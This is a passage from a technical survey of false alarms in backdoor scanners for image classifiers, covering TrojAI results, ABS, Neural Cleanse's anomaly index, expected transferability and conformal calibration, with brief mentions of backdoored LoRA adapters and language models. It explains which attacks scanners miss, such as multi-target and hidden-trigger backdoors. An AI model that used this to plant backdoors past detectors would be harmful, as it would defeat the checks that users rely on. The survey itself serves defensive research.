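| TrojAI round 2 | ABS, polygons | 218 of 552 (39%) | 254 of 276 (92%) |
| TrojAI round 2 | ABS, filters | 293 of 552 (53%) | 260 of 276 (94%) |
| TrojAI round 2 | Neural Cleanse, polygons | 332 of 552 (60%) | 180 of 276 (65%) |
| TrojAI round 3 | ABS, polygons | 208 of 504 (41%) | 235 of 252 (93%) |
| TrojAI round 3 | ABS, filters | 334 of 504 (66%) | 213 of 252 (85%) |
| TrojAI round 4 | ABS, polygons | 355 of 504 (70%) | 137 of 143 (96%) |
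| TrojAI round 4 | ABS, filters | 376 of 504 (75%) | 331 of 361 (92%) |
| ImageNet | ABS, patches | 7 of 17 (41%) | 7 of 7 (100%) |

Liu and colleagues list 252 backdoored models for the Neural Cleanse test, but the 48.3% accuracy in the same table is correct only if there were 276, the number of second-round models with polygon triggers. The table here therefore uses 276.

Two-thirds of the models in the second-round polygon test were clean, so a program that labeled every model clean would have been right 66.7% of the time without catching any attacks. ABS did better than that, at 71.0%, and Neural Cleanse did worse, at 48.3%.

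A user who doesn't know what kind of trigger to expect has to run both ABS searches, which adds to the false alarms. In the second round, the two searches together flagged at least 293 (53%) and at most 511 (93%) of the 552 clean models, depending on how many models both flagged.

Natural triggers also inflate the detection rates, because a backdoored model can have them too, and a scanner that finds one still reaches the correct verdict. If natural triggers are as common in backdoored models as in clean ones, Neural Cleanse would flag 60% of the backdoored models even if it found no injected triggers. It could reach its actual rate of 65% by finding the injected trigger in about one model in eight, assuming it finds the two kinds of trigger independently. By the same calculation, ABS finds the injected trigger in about 87% of the backdoored models in the second-round polygon test.

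False positive rates are high partly because a single small trigger is enough to flag a model. A model with 25 classes has 600 ordered pairs of classes. If each pair had a 1 in 1,000 chance of having a suspiciously small trigger, independently of the others, 45% of such models would have at least one.

False alarms also occur on models that don't classify synthetic traffic signs. The 17 clean ImageNet models in the table are ordinary public classifiers from the PyTorch site, and ABS flagged seven of them (41%). With so few models, the true rate could be much higher or lower.

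### The limit on trigger size

The number of false alarms depends heavily on the largest pattern that the scanner accepts. As noted earlier, the injected polygons in the second round ranged from 85 to 3,200 pixels. In an image of 224 × 224 pixels, that is 0.2% to 6.4% of the area. (NIST describes the triggers as covering 2% to 25% of the image, but those percentages may refer to the traffic sign.)

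Liu and colleagues varied the limit from 400 to 3,200 pixels. A higher limit let ABS catch more backdoored models, but false positives also rose steeply. At 3,200 pixels, ABS flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models, or over 72%.

A scanner's size limit doesn't necessarily have to be as large as the largest injected trigger. The second-round results in the table used a limit of 900 pixels, and ABS still flagged 92% of the models with polygon triggers. Some of those detections may have been natural triggers, but a search can also find a pattern much smaller than the injected one that activates the same backdoor, as Neural Cleanse did in its original tests.

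For the third and fourth rounds, Liu and colleagues set the limits at 1,600 and 1,200 pixels. They chose all three limits so that ABS would miss few backdoored models and produce many false alarms for their filter to remove. The counts therefore describe ABS at a permissive setting. Lowering the limit would reduce false alarms but cause ABS to miss more backdoored models.

Some attacks use triggers so large that this compromise breaks down. Liu and colleagues tested three of them with higher limits:

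- In a composite attack, the trigger is a combination of ordinary objects, such as a car and an airplane in the same picture. With a limit of 600 pixels on CIFAR-10 images, which have 1,024, ABS flagged all five backdoored models and all 20 clean ones.
- In a reflection attack, the trigger looks like the reflection of another picture in glass. With a limit of 256 pixels on CIFAR-10, ABS flagged all five backdoored models and 17 of the 20 clean ones.
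- In a hidden-trigger attack, the attacker slightly alters training images of the target class so that the model learns a trigger that never appears in them. On ImageNet, this needs a patch of about 60 × 60 pixels. With a limit of 4,000 pixels, ABS flagged all six backdoored models and 16 of the 17 clean ones.

The composite result is unsurprising, because 600 pixels is more than half the image. In the survey of public models, patterns optimized to fill half of a CIFAR-10 image almost always produced the chosen class on clean models. The ImageNet result is more informative, because the limit of 4,000 pixels is only 8% of the image. With that limit, ABS raised more than twice as many false alarms as the seven it raised on clean models from the same source in the ordinary patch test. In one clean model, it found a pattern with a shape like a pair of jeans in the center, and the target class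 was "jeans".

### Why the fourth round was worse

In the polygon search, the false positive rate rose from 41% in the third round to 70% in the fourth. Liu and colleagues attribute the increase to the drop to 2–5 clean images per class, which makes it easy to find a pattern that fits only those images. The size limit was lower in the fourth round, so it can't explain the increase.

The filter results are consistent with this explanation. A patch search can adjust thousands of pixel values, while a filter search applies the same small set of weights across the whole picture, which should make accidental fits to a few images harder. The filter search's false positive rate rose only from 66% to 75%. However, it had less room to rise, and the larger number of classes in the fourth round may have contributed to both increases.

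The effect also appeared on the hidden test models. The program measured scanners partly by AUC, the chance that a scanner scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. Without the filter, ABS scored 0.736 in the second round, 0.822 in the third and 0.549 in the fourth.

Some of the fourth-round false alarms therefore probably came from patterns that weren't natural triggers. A pattern that fails on new images doesn't expose a weakness an attacker could use, but the user still receives a report that the model is backdoored.

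### Clean models that several teams misjudged

The TrojAI final report gives much lower figures. Reese and colleagues took each team's best detector in a round, as long as its score met a minimum standard, and checked its verdicts on the hidden test models. They then counted the clean models that at least half of these detectors called backdoored. The image-classification rounds gave these results:

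| Round | Clean test models | Misjudged by at least half of the detectors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 7 | 14% |
| 2 | 72 | 2 | 3% |
| 3 | 144 | 11 | 8% |
| 4 | 144 | 6 | 4% |
| 11 | 108 | 1 | 1% |

These figures are consistent with the raw counts. Teams could adjust their detectors on about a thousand labeled training models before submitting them, and the count includes only each team's best attempt. In the second and fourth rounds, the best cross-entropy scores in the final report, 0.324 and 0.322, match the scores Liu and colleagues report for ABS with their filter. The count therefore almost certainly includes a corrected version of the same scanner.

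Results from another TrojAI entry, by a team at SRI International, suggest that tuning can matter a lot. The scanner inverts triggers and passes information about them to a classifier trained on labeled models. When Liu and colleagues replaced that classifier with a simple rule, the scanner flagged 272 of 552 clean second-round models (49%) and 59% of the backdoored ones. With the classifier, trained on 800 of the round's models, it flagged 17 of 158 other clean models (11%) and 82% of the backdoored ones. The two tests used different sets of models, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

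The second difference is that the final report counts a model only if several detectors misjudge it, so the count is a poor measure of how often any one detector raises a false alarm. The fourth round's count of six is consistent with an average false positive rate anywhere from 2% to almost 52%. The rate would be 2% if half of the detectors misjudged those six models and no detector made any other errors. It would be almost 52% if every detector misjudged those six and just under half misjudged each of the other 138.

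This may explain the low count in the second round, which had a reputation for false positives. Liu and colleagues report that most teams had an AUC below 0.80 in that round. Weak detectors could have made their errors on different models, or scored too poorly to be included. Reese and colleagues also found that a combination of the teams' best detectors outperformed the best single detector in every early round except the second, which suggests that the other detectors added little in that round.

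### The link with adversarial training

The TrojAI organizers responded to the false positives by changing how they trained the models. In October 2020, Kulp-McDowall announced in *Round 3 is Now Live!* (2020) that the program was moving straight to a third round, partly because of "concerns over false positives in the Round 2 data". The new models followed the same design but were also trained on adversarial examples. Liu and colleagues explain that this was meant to push classes farther apart and suppress natural triggers. According to one part of the final report, the adversarial training was instead meant to help the models train successfully, but the 2020 announcement fits Liu and colleagues' explanation better.

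The documentation for the round, NIST's *image-classification-dec2020*, describes making the adversarial examples either by projected gradient descent, which changes an image in 2 to 16 small steps, or by a faster method. In both, a number called epsilon limits how much any pixel value can change. The builders set it to 4, 8 or 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, and attacked either 10% or 30% of the batches of training images.

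The change seems to have helped with patches, since ABS had a lower false positive rate in the third round than in the second at the same size limit. It still flagged many clean models when the limit was high. The filter search's false positive rate rose from 53% to 66%. Training a model to resist small changes to individual pixels may do little to protect it against a filter that recolors the whole picture.

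Reese and colleagues later looked for settings that the commonly misjudged clean models had in common. They used a permutation test, which compares a group with random groups of the same size:

1. For one setting, such as epsilon, they took the values for the misjudged models.
2. They drew 10,000 random groups of the same size from the round's clean models.
3. They measured the distance between the misjudged group and each random group, and averaged the results. For numerical settings, they used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.
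4. They calculated the same average for each random group, comparing it with all the others.
5. They counted the setting as significant if the misjudged group's average was higher than those of 95% of the random groups.

As an invented example, suppose that 48 of 144 clean models had the highest epsilon, including five of the six misjudged models. Then one-sixth of the misjudged models would have an epsilon below the highest, compared with two-thirds of all the models, a gap of 0.5. Six models chosen at random would include five or more with the highest epsilon less than 2% of the time.

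The second and eleventh rounds had too few misjudged models for this test. In the fourth round, as mentioned earlier, epsilon was the only setting to pass the test's 95% threshold. Reese and colleagues report that misjudged clean models tended to have stronger adversarial training, though not in every round they tested. Many models with a high epsilon were also judged correctly.

This is weak evidence that adversarial training causes false alarms. The fourth-round result is based on six models. Reese and colleagues also tested each setting separately, and at this threshold, on average one in 20 unrelated settings would pass by chance. They say that finding a causal link would take further analysis.

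The link, if real, is compatible with the improvement in the third round. Adversarial training could make small natural patches rarer while making a model unusual in other ways that cause a detector to misclassify it. Some TrojAI detectors analyzed a model's weights without searching for a trigger, so they could wrongly flag a model with strong adversarial training even if it has no natural trigger.

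A separate analysis in the final report looked only at backdoored models, using software that searches for possible causal relationships. In the fourth round, it found a possible link between the best detector's scores and the number of steps used to make the adversarial examples. The effect was small, and detection was easiest at the middle setting, so the result doesn't show that more adversarial training makes detection steadily harder. A direct test would be to train otherwise identical clean models with different values of epsilon and run the same detectors on all of them.

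### A recent test on 48 clean models

False alarms also occur with newer scanners that don't rely on finding a small patch. In *LoRA as Oracle*, Arazzi and Nocera (2026) keep the model's weights fixed and train low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. For each class, they train one on clean images and another on synthetic images generated from the model. They expect an attacker's target class to need only a small adjustment, in a direction similar to that of the existing weights. The scanner raises an alarm when both adapters point to the same suspicious class.

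Arazzi and Nocera ran a backdoor scanner on 48 clean models, training three for each combination of four datasets and four network designs. The scanner flagged 12 of them, or 25%. Ten of the false alarms came from the 24 models trained on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10, which have ten classes each. The other two came from the 24 models trained on German traffic signs or CIFAR-100, which have 43 and 100 classes.

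Arazzi and Nocera attribute this pattern to how the scanner combines its two lists of suspicious classes, which are less likely to overlap when there are more classes. If each list contained two classes picked at random, the lists would overlap 38% of the time with ten classes, 9% with 43 and 4% with 100. That would produce about nine false alarms in the first group of models and two in the second, very close to the actual results. These false alarms could therefore be coincidences unrelated to natural triggers. In a class-pair search, having more classes has the opposite effect because it gives the scanner more chances to find a small trigger.

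When the scanner flagged a clean model, its automatic repair lowered the model's accuracy by 2.7 percentage points on average and by 4.7 at most. In 89 models backdoored by poisoning 20% of the training images, the two adapters agreed on one class in 70% of the models, and that class was the attacker's target in 98% of those cases. In a CIFAR-10 test with only 1% of the images poisoned, the adapters agreed on one class in 46% of the backdoored models, only slightly more than the 42% of clean ten-class models that the scanner flagged.

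## Outlier thresholds within a single model

The false positive rate of ABS depended on a size limit chosen in advance. Neural Cleanse needs no such limit because it compares the trigger sizes of a model's classes with one another. This makes Neural Cleanse easy to use on a single downloaded model, but its result depends on how much trigger sizes vary among unattacked classes.

### The anomaly index

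Let s(c) be the size of the trigger found for class c. The scanner turns these sizes into a verdict in four steps:

1. It finds M, the median size over all classes.
2. It measures how far each class lies from the median, |s(c) − M|, and takes the median of these distances. This is the median absolute deviation, or MAD.
3. It computes an anomaly index for each class, |s(c) − M| / (1.4826 × MAD).
4. It flags a class if the index is above 2 and the trigger is smaller than the median. An unusually large trigger only means that the class is hard to reach.

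The constant 1.4826 converts the MAD into a standard deviation. In a normal distribution, half of all values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the median, so the MAD equals 0.6745 standard deviations, and 1/0.6745 is 1.4826. If trigger sizes are normally distributed, a flagged class is more than two standard deviations below the median. About 95% of normal values lie within two standard deviations, which is why Wang and colleagues say a class with an index above 2 has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier.

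Suppose a clean model has ten classes with trigger sizes of 50, 62, 70, 75, 78, 80, 84, 88, 92 and 97. The median is 79. The sorted distances from it are 1, 1, 4, 5, 9, 9, 13, 17, 18 and 29, so the MAD is 9. Multiplying by 1.4826 gives 13.3, and the class at 50 has an index of 29/13.3, or about 2.2. The scanner reports a backdoor, but the class only has a compact distinguishing feature, like the antler in the CIFAR-10 experiment. If its trigger size were 53 instead of 50, the index would be 1.95 and the model would pass.

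Outliers distort the median and the MAD less than the mean and the ordinary standard deviation. If an attacker reduced the smallest trigger from 50 to 10, the median and the MAD would stay the same and the index would rise to 5.2. The same class would be only 2.6 standard deviations below the mean, because the outlier inflates the standard deviation.

### What the 95% figure assumes

The 95% is the share of ordinary values that fall within two standard deviations. It is not the probability that an attacker chose the flagged class, which also depends on how common backdoors are. Because the scanner flags only small triggers, only the lower tail matters, and it holds about 2.3% of ordinary values.

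Even that figure holds only for a normal distribution. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that trigger sizes can't be negative and are distributed asymmetrically, but say that later work found the MAD suitable for asymmetric data too. This supports using the MAD to measure spread, but it doesn't justify the 95% figure, because the share of values beyond a cut-off depends on the shape of the distribution. In a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal one, 6.4% of values would fall below the cut-off instead of 2.3%.

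A wide spread in trigger sizes can also make the scanner miss attacks. Because no trigger can be smaller than zero, the index of a small trigger can't exceed M / (1.4826 × MAD). If the MAD is more than about a third of the median, the index stays below 2, and the scanner would pass a model even if changing a single pixel were enough to reach the target class. In the ten-class example, this would happen with a MAD of 27.

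### Many classes, many chances

As with class pairs, the chance of a false flag in a clean model rises with the number of classes. If each of K untouched classes independently has a 2.3% chance of scoring above 2, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.977ᴷ. The table shows this chance for several values of K, along with the cut-off that would hold it to 5%.

| Classes | Chance of at least one false flag | Expected number of false flags | Cut-off needed for 5% |
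|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21% | 0.2 | 2.57 |
| 43 | 63% | 1.0 | 3.04 |
| 100 | 90% | 2.3 | 3.28 |
| 1,283 | Nearly 100% | 29 | 3.94 |

These figures treat the MAD as an exact measure of spread, but with only ten classes it is a rough estimate, which tends to make false flags more frequent.

The YouTube face classifier from the original Neural Cleanse tests has the largest number in the table. In the backdoored version, the scanner flagged the attacker's target and 23 people who were not targets, which is close to the 29 expected by chance. But in the clean version, no class scored above 2. If trigger sizes were independent and normally distributed, the odds against this would be more than a trillion to one, so the clean model's sizes must have violated these assumptions. The table is therefore useful for checking the claim of 95% confidence, but it does not reliably predict how many classes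 the scanner will flag in a particular model.

Wang and colleagues don't regard the 23 extra flags as a problem. They argue that these classes are more vulnerable than the rest, that users benefit from the warning, and that their repair method fixes all vulnerable classes without hurting the model's performance. That answer is reasonable for someone who plans to repair the model anyway, but less helpful to someone who wants to know whether there was an attack or which person the attacker wanted to impersonate.

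A stricter cut-off can miss a real backdoor. The attacker's target in the same face classifier had an index of about 3.92. The cut-off of 3.94 in the table would have removed most or all of the false flags, but it would also have narrowly missed this target.

### Two classes, three classes and several targets

With two classes, the index is always the same. Let the two trigger sizes be a and b, with a smaller than b. The median is (a + b)/2, and both classes are (b − a)/2 away from it, so the MAD is also (b − a)/2. The index is

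[(b − a)/2] / [1.4826 × (b − a)/2] = 1/1.4826 ≈ 0.67.

When a model has only two classes, the trigger sizes cancel out of Neural Cleanse's anomaly index. A trigger of one pixel for one class and a thousand for the other would still give 0.67, so the scanner passes every two-class model. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) proves this. Neural Cleanse is therefore unsuitable for many practical classifiers, such as those that decide whether a medical scan shows a disease.

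The test works little better with three classes. If the sizes are a, b and c in increasing order, the median is b and the MAD is the smaller of the two gaps, b − a and c − b. The smallest trigger scores above 2 only if the lower gap is at least about three times the upper one, so the result depends largely on how close in size the two larger triggers are. Sizes of 60, 79 and 85 give an index of 2.1, while sizes of 10, 79 and 150 give 0.67.

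The method also assumes that most classes are untouched, so that the median and the MAD describe ordinary classes. Suppose a model has five classes with trigger sizes of 10, 60, 70, 80 and 100, and the attacker targeted the first. The median is 70, the MAD is 10 and the index is 4.0. If the attacker also targets the class at 70 and reduces its trigger to 12, the median falls to 60, the MAD rises to 40, and the smallest trigger's index drops to 0.84. The scanner then detects nothing, even though three of the five classes are untouched.

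Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, observed this effect in classifiers trained on ten random sets of five CIFAR-10 classes. They applied the MAD rule, with a cut-off of 2, to the sizes of faint whole-image changes rather than the sizes of patches. The rule was correct for six of ten models with one target class but only two of ten with two targets. It also flagged three of ten clean models.

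### Clean models that scored above 2

Published tests confirm that the cut-off can fail on clean models with more classes. In *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts*, Tian, Suya and colleagues (2021) trained ten clean MobileNet classifiers on photographs of German traffic signs, and Neural Cleanse flagged six of them. They had run the trigger search three times for each class and kept the smallest result, to avoid poor local optima. The 60% rate is close to the 63% in the table for 43 classes, but the match may be a coincidence. There were only ten models, and Tian and colleagues chose this case to illustrate a high false positive rate.

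Ordinary backdoored models of the same design still usually had a higher index than these clean ones, with an AUC of 0.84 in Tian and colleagues' comparison. They call the choice of threshold "somewhat arbitrary" and report AUC throughout. But a user deciding what to do with a single model needs a threshold, and the obvious way to improve on a threshold of 2 is to learn one from models known to be clean.

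Such a threshold may not carry over to models trained differently. Tian and colleagues also trained clean models to keep their accuracy after being compressed to run on a phone. These models tended to have lower anomaly indexes than ordinary clean ones.

Qiu and colleagues trained clean and backdoored versions of four large networks on CIFAR-10 and, separately, on the German signs. The scanner flagged two of the eight clean models, a VGG19 and a ResNet101 trained on the signs. It missed five of the eight backdoored models, although every trigger covered only 3.5% of the image and worked more than 99% of the time. No single cut-off could have corrected both kinds of error, because the two clean models scored higher than the five backdoored models it missed.

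Qiu and colleagues suggest that complex networks make inversion harder. The pattern recovered for the attacked class in deeper networks tended to look like the class itself rather than the attacker's trigger. If the search returns ordinary class features for every class, attacked or not, the attacked class is unlikely to stand out. But the experiment used only one model per combination, so it can't show how often each kind of error occurs.

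The largest of these tests, in Xiang, Miller and Kesidis's *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2020), ran four variants of Neural Cleanse on 25 clean ResNet-20 models trained on CIFAR-10. Each variant flagged between one and seven models, or 4% to 28%, compared with the 21% expected for ten classes under the normal assumption. The variants differed in how they measured and penalized the pattern's size and in how often the pattern had to work. Relaxing the required success rate from 80% to 50% reduced false alarms from four to one, which suggests that a seemingly minor setting can matter as much as the cut-off.

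### A p-value for the most suspicious pair

In the same paper, Xiang and colleagues propose a test that accounts for the number of comparisons. For each ordered pair of classes, they search for the smallest change that, when added to the pixel values of images from one class, makes the classifier assign at least 80% of them to the other. With K classes there are K(K − 1) such changes, or 90 for CIFAR-10. They then compute r, the reciprocal of each change's size, so a suspiciously small change gives a large r.

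Xiang and colleagues next estimate what values of r are normal for this model. An attack on one target class can affect at most K − 1 pairs, one for each possible source class, so they set aside the K − 1 largest values. For CIFAR-10, this leaves 81 of the 90. They fit the remaining values with a gamma distribution, which is skewed and allows only positive values. If the model is clean, the values set aside are the upper end of the ordinary range, and ignoring them would make the fitted tail too short. The fit corrects for this by treating the remaining values as a sample cut off at a known point.

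Let G(r) be the fitted probability that one ordinary pair has a value of at most r. If pairs are independent, the probability that all of them do is G(r) raised to the power K(K − 1). The p-value of the largest observed value is therefore

p = 1 − G(r_max)^(K(K−1)).

The scanner reports a backdoor if p is below 0.05. Suppose that only one ordinary pair in 1,000 would exceed the value of the most suspicious pair in a ten-class model. The model passes because, with 90 pairs, the chance that at least one goes that far is 8.6%, even though the value would look very suspicious if only one pair had been tested. The scanner would report a backdoor only if fewer than about one ordinary pair in 1,750 exceeded the value.

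On the 25 clean CIFAR-10 models, none of the five variants of this test raised a false alarm at the 0.05 level. Each variant also caught at least 92% of the backdoored models in each of three groups. Even at the 0.2 level, which should produce five false alarms among 25 clean models, no variant produced more than two. Xiang and colleagues explain that few of the real values lay in the upper tail of the fitted gamma distribution, so the p-values were too high on average. The stated error rate was therefore inaccurate here too, but the actual rate was lower than stated.

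The comparison with Neural Cleanse doesn't isolate the effect of the p-value, because the two methods also search for different things. The attacks in this test made faint changes to pixel values, and a search for such changes is better suited to finding them than a search for patches. The experiment with five classes is fairer, since it applied both verdict rules to the same kind of search. The p-value flagged one of ten clean models and the MAD rule flagged three, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The p-value's advantage was clearer for backdoored models with one target, where it detected all ten and the MAD rule detected six.

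With two targets, the p-value test detected no attacks. Setting aside K − 1 values removes the effects of one attack, but the values from a second attack remain in the fit and make extreme values look ordinary. The test also fails with two classes, because setting aside one of the two values leaves only one for the fit.

Similar classes also remain a problem. A model that already mislabels some cats as dogs needs only a small change to mislabel 80% of them. Xiang and colleagues correct for this by estimating how large a change would have produced the existing errors and adding it to the measured size. However, they acknowledge that a model may rarely confuse two classes even if they are very similar. If the TrojAI model described earlier reliably told its two blue octagons apart, the correction would be close to zero, and the pair could still look like the result of an attack.

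### Expected transferability

The 2022 paper by Xiang and colleagues evaluates each possible target class separately instead of comparing classes with each other. Its statistic, expected transferability (ET), measures whether a change made to fool the model on one image also fools it on another.

In the two-class case, each image x has a smallest change that gives it the other label. In practice, a search finds only changes within some margin ε of the smallest. An image y of the same class is transferable from x if at least one of these near-smallest changes also gives y the other label. ET is the probability that y is transferable from x when both are random images of the class.

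The cut-off of 1/2 comes from a short calculation. For any two images, the changes transfer in both directions, in neither direction or in only one. Let P_both and P_neither be the probabilities of the first two outcomes. Because the images are interchangeable, a one-way transfer goes from x to y half of the time, so

ET = P_both + ½(1 − P_both − P_neither) = ½ + ½(P_both − P_neither).

ET is therefore above 1/2 exactly when transfer in both directions is more common than no transfer at all. In a backdoored model, the attacker's trigger is a small change that works on nearly every image, so a search on one image is likely to find a change that works on others. If the trigger works on every image and is no larger than ε, ET is exactly 1. In a clean model, the smallest change for one image usually exploits something particular to that image and fails on others.

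The statement about clean models has been observed but not proven. To check it, Xiang and colleagues took 50 pairs of images for each of six clean classifiers and searched for the smallest change that worked on both images in a pair. For most pairs, this shared change was larger than the one needed for either image alone. Even a strong natural trigger breaks this pattern only if it works on many images and is nearly as small as the changes tailored to each one. This is harder than being smaller than the triggers for other classes.

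To estimate ET, the scanner uses 20 images per class and repeats the search on each image from random starting points. After each search, it tries the result on the other 19 images and records which ones change label. It stops once four searches in a row add no new images. The estimate is the average share of images recorded this way.

Unlike trigger size, ET is a probability, so its scale doesn't depend on image size. Xiang and colleagues found that masks for 96 × 96 photographs were generally larger than masks for 32 × 32 ones, for both attacked and clean classes, so a fixed pixel limit that suited one dataset didn't suit the other.

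Xiang and colleagues tested the cut-off of 1/2 on 145 clean two-class models trained on pairs of classes from six datasets. With a search for faint pixel changes, the scanner flagged none of them. With the Neural Cleanse search for patches, it flagged 14, or about 10%. Six of these were among the 45 CIFAR-10 models and four were among the 20 trained on TinyImageNet. The scanner found every target class in 136 of 145 models backdoored with pixel changes and in 103 of 105 backdoored with patches. They suggest running both searches, which would mean accepting the 10% false positive rate.

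Xiang and colleagues hypothesize that the false positives occur because some classes have a key feature that fits into a small area, but they say this needs further validation. If a patch search on one image recovers this feature, the resulting patch will probably work on other images too. Under this hypothesis, the clean models had natural triggers. This fits the wings, antlers and beaks that other researchers have found. It would also explain why only the patch search was affected, since a faint change spread over the whole picture can't add a feature like a wing.

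A poor search could also be responsible. The argument for the cut-off holds only when the changes are close to the smallest possible, and the Neural Cleanse search sometimes returns patterns far larger than necessary. A patch that is larger than one image needs is more likely to work on other images, which would raise ET without any distinctive feature. Repeating the test on the 14 flagged models with a better patch search would help decide between the two explanations, because a poor search would be an unlikely cause if ET stayed above 1/2.

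ET can also handle more than two classes, by treating all classes except the possible target as one. In the five-class experiment, it classified all 30 models correctly, including those with two targets. On full datasets with 10 or 100 classes, the highest ET among three clean models was 0.27, and the lowest among nine backdoored models was 0.65. All of these tests used the search for faint pixel changes, which had produced no false positives with two classes. Xiang and colleagues don't report a patch search on a model with many classes, where compact features would have many more chances to push the ET of one class above 1/2.

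## Calibrating a scanner on clean reference models

Using a cut-off based on a normal distribution, Neural Cleanse flagged six of the ten clean traffic-sign classifiers that Tian and colleagues trained. A user who has models known to be clean can measure the ordinary range of scores instead of assuming it. The user runs the scanner on these reference models and flags a new model only if its score would be rare among them. The user then doesn't flag a new model for having a small natural trigger if clean models usually have one just as small.

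### From a score to a p-value

The scanner has to give each model a single score, such as the highest anomaly index among its classes. Suppose that higher scores are more suspicious and that the user has N reference models. Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods based on ranks, gives the new model a p-value of

p = (1 + number of reference scores at least as high as the new one) / (N + 1).

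If the new model is clean and comes from the same source as the references, its score is equally likely to have any rank among all N + 1 models. With 99 references, it has a 5% chance of being among the five highest. Flagging models with p ≤ 0.05 therefore causes false alarms on at most 5% of clean models on average, whatever the distribution of scores. Having many classes no longer inflates this rate, as long as the reference models have the same number.

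Even a new score higher than those of all N reference models has a p-value of 1/(N + 1), so a scanner needs at least 19 reference models to raise an alarm at the 5% level and at least 99 at the 1% level. With 18, the lowest possible p-value is 1/19, or 5.3%, which is too high for an alarm at the 5% level. *IDEA* (2026) presents a detector for AI agents that operate graphical interfaces, which follows this rule by setting its threshold to infinity when it has too few clean scores.

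Some recent work on language models uses far fewer reference models. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports a threshold that flags none of four clean low-rank adapters, but cautions that this result applies only to those four. A fifth clean adapter from the same source would have a 20% chance of scoring above all of them. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports scans of three families of small language models, and bases the threshold for one family on a single clean model. Another clean model from that family would have a 50% chance of exceeding it.

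Even with 19 references, the 5% false positive rate is an average over all the reference sets the user might have drawn. If the 19 models happen to have low scores, the threshold will be too low. About 14% of such sets would give a false positive rate above 10%. With 99 references and the same 5% level, 2.5% of sets would.

### Training small clean models as references

Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023) applied conformal prediction to image classifiers in their certified backdoor detector, CBD. They assume that the user has only a small set of clean images, because a user who already had accurate clean models for the same task could use one of those instead of the suspect. CBD trains its own reference models, called shadow models, on the clean images, using the same network design as the suspect.

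CBD doesn't search for a trigger. It scores each model by its local dominant probability (LDP), as follows:

1. It takes one correctly classified image from each class.
2. It adds random noise to each image 1,024 times and records how often the model predicts each class.
3. It averages these proportions over all the images. The largest average is the LDP.

Suppose a model has four classes. If noise never changes a label, each class receives an average of 25% of the noisy copies, which is the lowest possible LDP. If a backdoor makes the model assign 40% of the noisy copies from the other three classes to the target, the LDP rises to 55%. Xiang and colleagues expect a backdoor to raise the LDP because a trigger that makes a small change and still works under noise puts a region of the target class close to every image.

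Training 100 shadow models for each of three datasets, using images from a reserve of 5,000, took 31 to 45 seconds per model on one graphics card. The 50 shadow models for TinyImageNet took 41 minutes each to train.

Because the shadow models have so little training data, their LDPs vary widely and some are very high. These high scores raise the threshold and make CBD miss backdoors. It can compensate by treating the m highest reference scores as outliers. The adjusted p-value is

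q = 1 − (1 + min{number of reference scores below the new one, N − m}) / (N − m + 1).

With m = 0, this is the plain formula without the 1 in the numerator, so q can be zero and CBD can raise an alarm with fewer than 19 references. The false positive rate can then be well above the stated level α. Let l be α(N − m + 1) rounded down. CBD flags a model if at most m + l of the references score as high as it does. For a clean model from the same source, this happens with probability (m + l + 1)/(N + 1).

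The guarantee that Xiang and colleagues prove also accounts for variation between random reference sets. The false positive rate for a random reference set is no more likely to exceed any given value than a random number from a Beta(m + l + 1, N − m − l) distribution, whose mean is the probability above. As the number of references grows, the bound approaches α + (1 − α)m/N, which is 24% at a stated level of 5% with a fifth of the references treated as outliers.

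The table compares the average rate under this bound with the rates they measured using 100 shadow models and a stated level of 5%. The last column gives the average across three kinds of trigger on the three datasets.

| References treated as outliers | Average under the bound | False positives, German signs | False positives, house numbers | False positives, CIFAR-10 | Backdoored models detected |
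|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 77% |
| 10 | 14.9% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 86% |
| 20 | 24.8% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 89% |

Neural Cleanse flagged 20% of the clean models on German signs, 40% on house numbers and 20% on CIFAR-10, and detected 68% of the backdoored ones. CBD without the adjustment raised fewer false alarms and detected more backdoors. With the adjustment, it detected even more, but its false positive rate on CIFAR-10 was about as high as the bound allows, far above the "5%" that a user might mistake for that rate.

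CBD is also guaranteed to detect any trigger that makes a small enough change and withstands noise well enough. The proof uses only the trigger's effect on the model, so it also applies to natural triggers, and CBD would have to flag a clean model whose natural trigger met the same conditions. The false positive rate can stay low only if such triggers are rare, or if the shadow models have them too and the threshold rises as a result.

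### When the references differ from the tested model

These guarantees depend on exchangeability, which means that if the new model is clean, reordering its score and the reference models' scores does not change their joint distribution. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026), which computes conformal p-values for suspicious image-caption pairs, describes this as the only requirement. It is hard to meet for models because many training choices can shift a scanner's scores.

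CBD violates that condition by design, since vendors train their models on far more data than the shadow models get. Xiang and colleagues argue that the mismatch makes false alarms rarer, because models with less training tend to have higher LDPs. Their guarantee needs only this weaker condition, which they observed on all four datasets. It also helps explain why CBD had no false alarms on the German signs or house numbers.

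The mismatch makes detection harder, though. With the CIFAR-10 shadow models trained on only 100 images per class and 20 references treated as outliers, the false positive rate fell from 25% to 0%, but the detection rate for small patches also fell, from 75% to 35%. For a scanner based on trigger size, less training data may not shift the scores in the same safe direction.

The balance of the training data mattered less. Xiang and colleagues trained 20 clean models on equal numbers of each digit and 20 with 4,400 extra images of one digit. The average LDPs were 0.445 and 0.429, a difference well within what chance could produce. They note that another detector raises false alarms on clean models trained on unbalanced data, so this result is specific to the LDP.

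A difference in a single training setting can push a clean model's score above the threshold. Khilar set a threshold at the highest score among clean language models, then tested six other clean models. Two of them, trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, scored 5% and 6% above it. Rescaling each model's weight changes to a common size removed both false alarms, which suggests that a user can correct for a training difference whose effect is well understood.

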